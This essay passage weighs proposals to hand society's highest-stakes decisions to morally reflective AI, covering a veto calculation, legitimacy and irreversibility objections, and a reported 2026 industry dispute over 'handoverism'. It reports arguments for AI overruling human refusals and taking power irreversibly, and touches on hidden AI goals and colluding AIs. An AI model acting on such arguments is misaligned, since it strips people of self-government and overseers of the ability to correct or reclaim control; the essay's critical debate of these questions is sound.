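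Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it. If moral belief always brings some motivation, people who suspect that the truth is inconvenient have a reason not to find out, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, a whole society might accept the AI's answer without changing its behavior.

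People might be more willing to do good if they were much richer. A person's tenth house does much less for her than her first, but the ten-thousandth child she saves from malaria matters as much as the first. Anyone with even a slight wish to do good might therefore give away most of a large enough fortune. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this argument, but today's billionaires give away little of what they could. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish desires also have no limit. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for the sake of owning them.

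Even a society that cared about the answers could fail to act on them. Competition might shape the future without anyone choosing it, or a false but catchy idea might spread and discourage people from ever reconsidering it. People might also make the most important decisions too early. Suppose a treaty gives each galaxy to whoever reaches it first, and fifty years later everyone agrees that this was a mistake. It would be too late to fix if the probes had already left and couldn't be recalled.

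### The proposal to let AI decide

If people are likely to ignore good answers, one solution is to stop asking them to act on the answers. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions itself. The essay is a personal guest post for Forethought, and it gives three main reasons:

- **Virtue.** Evolution shaped people without any regard for morality, but developers can try to make AI as honest and compassionate as they like. The blogger would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough for the job.
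- **Competence.** Somebody will have to divide up space without wasting most of it on competition, and deal with weapons that let a small group threaten a whole civilisation.
- **Speed.** Some threats may develop faster than any person can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to ordinary progress in a world where everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day.

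The AI should also keep reflecting, because permanently fixing 21st-century human values would be as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had fixed theirs. If there are moral truths, the AI should follow them. Otherwise, it should act like a parliament of the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, 50% of the seats might go to people who want as much total welfare as possible, 30% to people who see no moral reason to create extra happy lives, and 20% to people who think an extra life is good only above some level of happiness.

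The blogger guesses that such a compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of following the true morality, and that a future nobody steered would achieve less than a tenth of what the compromise would. If so, a future run by people in the usual way would be worth less than 1% of the best one. Much of the case for handing decisions to AI depends on these guesses.

Before it happens, the blogger wants to see six things:

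1. strong evidence that the AI has no hidden goals
2. more skill at philosophy than the best humans, and a real interest in moral truth
3. willingness to keep changing its values
4. stable preferences that change only for good reasons
5. far greater intelligence than any person's, before it takes most of the decisions
6. a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company, followed by a period when people make the biggest decisions mostly in consultation with AI

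Current AI does not meet these demanding conditions, and it would be hard to know when a later AI did, because people can't easily check an AI's motives or its philosophy. The trial run is the easiest to carry out, but running a company well is weak evidence that an AI would judge well which beings to create.

The blogger answers several objections, including that handing over control would disenfranchise humanity. The blogger replies that nearly all future beings will probably be digital, and that people who stay in charge may completely ignore the interests of digital beings. One way to hand over control would be to give digital minds political rights, after which they would outvote everyone else. Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, so the blogger thinks billions would benefit for each person who lost influence.

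This is a serious argument for protecting digital minds but a weaker one for letting them govern, because whoever creates the voters can choose how they vote. If the bliss faction can produce a trillion minds that sincerely love bliss, it can win every election from then on.

A second objection is that a philosophical AI might pursue something people would hate. The blogger replies that human values will change over long periods anyway, probably towards whatever spreads best, so keeping humans in charge wouldn't preserve today's values. People could also make a deal in which they keep the solar system and AI decides what happens everywhere else. Like a trade between the factions, this would suit many people but not the citizen. The deal would also last only as long as the AI, which would control everything else, honoured it.

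The third worry is that a company or government could seize power by building the AI that takes over. Governments might ban AI that serves any single group, or have an international project build the AI instead. Or they could require leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, while investigators check that the AIs aren't colluding. Requiring agreement would make a power grab much harder, though it would help less with mistakes that all the AIs had learned from the same books.

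### Should people keep a veto?

People could instead keep the right to refuse what AI proposes. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, which would only make him play worse. But a society that refuses a proposal can usually wait, unlike a chess player, who has to make some other move.

How much this matters is easy to work out. Suppose AI recommends 100 plans, of which 95 are good and 5 are bad, and the citizen judges each plan correctly 70% of the time. If she has a veto, she will block 28.5 good plans and 3.5 bad ones on average. Count each good plan as worth 1:

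| | Total without a veto | Total with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| A bad plan does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, and a blocked good plan keeps 95% of its value | −5 | 64 |
| A bad plan does only as much harm as a good one does good, and a blocked good plan is lost | 90 | 65 |

In the first case the veto is well worth having, even though the citizen is a much worse judge than the AI. She would probably find the AI's mistakes harder to spot than other people's, because they would come with good arguments. But even if she caught only one bad plan in ten, the total would be about 4, which is better than −5. Creating a trillion minds looks like the first case, because nobody could reverse it. Responding to an attack in the next three seconds looks more like the second, and there the chess comparison is fair.

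A veto doesn't help if people refuse good plans forever. Bentham's Bulldog expects that if the AI concludes humanity should do something about the suffering of wild animals, people will ignore it, just as many who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. The improvements people most need may be the ones they most dislike, because they have already made the more appealing ones. This is probably the best argument for letting AI decide, but also the most worrying, because it justifies overruling people when they disagree.

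### The case against handing over

**Legitimacy** is about who has the right to decide, not who would decide best. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, writes that people who build AI in San Francisco talk casually about a benevolent AI running everything. She finds it hard to see "what democracy would mean in such a world", or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would be willing to tell a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was aligned.

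Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already hand power to elected representatives, and that nobody thinks voters should choose which cancer treatments to develop. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and they can cut the budget of a medical agency that ignores what patients want. People tolerate losing an election partly because they can campaign again. If a permanent AI ruler decided against a faction, its members could not vote it out and would have only the AI's assurance that the decision was right.

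People could vote to hand decisions over to AI, which would answer part of the objection, but their grandchildren wouldn't have voted. If the grandchildren could reverse the handover, people would still be in charge in the way that matters most.

**Responsibility** is harder to assign when AI decides. If a minister approves creating the trillion minds and they turn out to be miserable, voters can remove her and a court might punish her. If an AI approves it, its developers can blame the AI, and officials can point out that they only followed the law. It is also unclear what punishing the AI would achieve.

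Pope Leo XIV warned AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he also called machines instruments, not persons, and wanted decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. His position leaves room for AI as an adviser but opposes handing decisions to AIs by giving them the vote.

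His warning about rights is less convincing if some digital minds are conscious. A farmer is fully responsible for how he treats his cows, and laws against cruelty make his responsibility clearer. Legal protection for digital minds could work the same way. Letting an AI own property or sign contracts is much more likely than such protection to help its developers avoid blame.

Self-government may also be worth something in itself. Most adults would resent having a guardian choose their job and their friends, even if they knew the guardian chose better than they would. The same could be true of a society. Bentham's Bulldog thinks democratic participation plausibly matters only for its results, and that even if it matters in itself, galaxies full of happy beings might matter more.

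People learn to judge policies by making them and living with the results. If a society made no important decisions for a century, few of its people could tell whether the AI was still making good ones. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar loss of understanding even without any formal transfer of power. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as worrying that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

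Irreversibility seems the most important objection to letting AI decide. Bentham's Bulldog answers that leaving power with humans is risky too, because they have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and doubts that power passing from people to AI is any safer than power passing from AI back to people. But people who keep power can still hand it over later, while people who have handed it over can take it back only if the AI lets them or they can overpower it. The blogger would like an early handover to include a legal way for humans to retake control, such as a constitutional convention. That would be a valuable safeguard, but it relies on the AI to obey the law when it thinks people are making a mistake.

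### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly about these questions in the autumn of 2026. In a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged his audience to reject a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He later published the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

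Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with discussions inside the company. Critics described this view as a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Mills also included past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that there would also be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

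Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes AI governing society, but often favours letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would also limit how far AI develops its own successors without human supervision.

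The public positions of Amodei's rivals are hard to tell apart from his. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei accused unnamed executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

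Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handing over to AI, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with everything he has said in public.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but AI can end up governing by taking on one task after another, without anyone deciding to hand over power. Suppose a finance minister lets AI forecast tax revenue, then draft the budget, then answer parliament's questions about it. Each is a task, and she signs every document. After ten years she may be unable to explain why the budget contains what it does, and a minister who wrote her own would produce a worse one. An OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks organisations drift this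 way whatever their original goals, because those that rely more on AI do better.

Mowshowitz therefore thinks that people can oppose a handover without having a plan to avoid one. Every alternative he knows of seems to him worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence at all. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI to monitor other AI, so that people stay in control and well-behaved systems stay ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz says the proposal would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

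### What can wait for better AI

A question can wait until AI can help with it if nobody has to act on the answer before then and waiting doesn't let someone else settle it first. Much of moral philosophy meets both conditions, but a good deal of ordinary politics doesn't.

| Question | Can it wait? |
|---|---|
| Is it good to create happy beings? | Yes, until somebody can create them in large numbers |
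| Who should get which galaxies? | The final division can, but a rule against early claims can't |
| What do people owe digital minds? | A full theory can, but basic protections can't, because developers may create such minds first |
| Should AI make the highest-stakes decisions? | Yes, as long as people keep the power to refuse |
| Who controls the first superintelligent AI? | No, because they may choose which questions anyone gets to ask it |

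MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some solutions are possible only before superintelligence arrives. Their clearest example is an agreement to share power. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner could take everything. If a country values its share of the world by the square root of its size, a half chance of 100% is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, while a certain 50% is worth √50, or about 7.1, so both countries should agree in advance to split. Once one of them has won, it holds a share worth √100 = 10 and would fall to 7.1 by splitting, so it has no selfish reason to sign. The argument fails for a side like the bliss faction, which wants as much as it can get and values a half chance of everything as much as a certain half.

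Other preparations take a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, so that no one group can monopolise AI. They also want governments to start using AI tools for forecasting and negotiation now, and to remove rules that would needlessly prevent officials from using better ones later. This would help with the second and fourth steps people have to take. Voters are more likely to believe an adviser that has been right for ten years than one introduced last month, and officials can't act quickly on good advice if the process takes three years. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that the Pope thinks the most urgent challenge is finding international bodies to put ethical principles into practice.

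Getting people to care may take the longest, so that work has to start before anyone proves that digital minds suffer. Anthis favoured working to widen the range of beings that people take seriously, partly because a society that ignores digital minds won't be moved by proof of their suffering.

AI developers also have to decide now how their models should handle open questions. In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic hopes Claude will follow the true ethics, if there is one. If there isn't, it hopes Claude will follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into, and failing that, the ideals in the guidance itself, as people committed to them would refine them. This postpones nearly every moral question, but Anthropic still had to decide the order of the three options.
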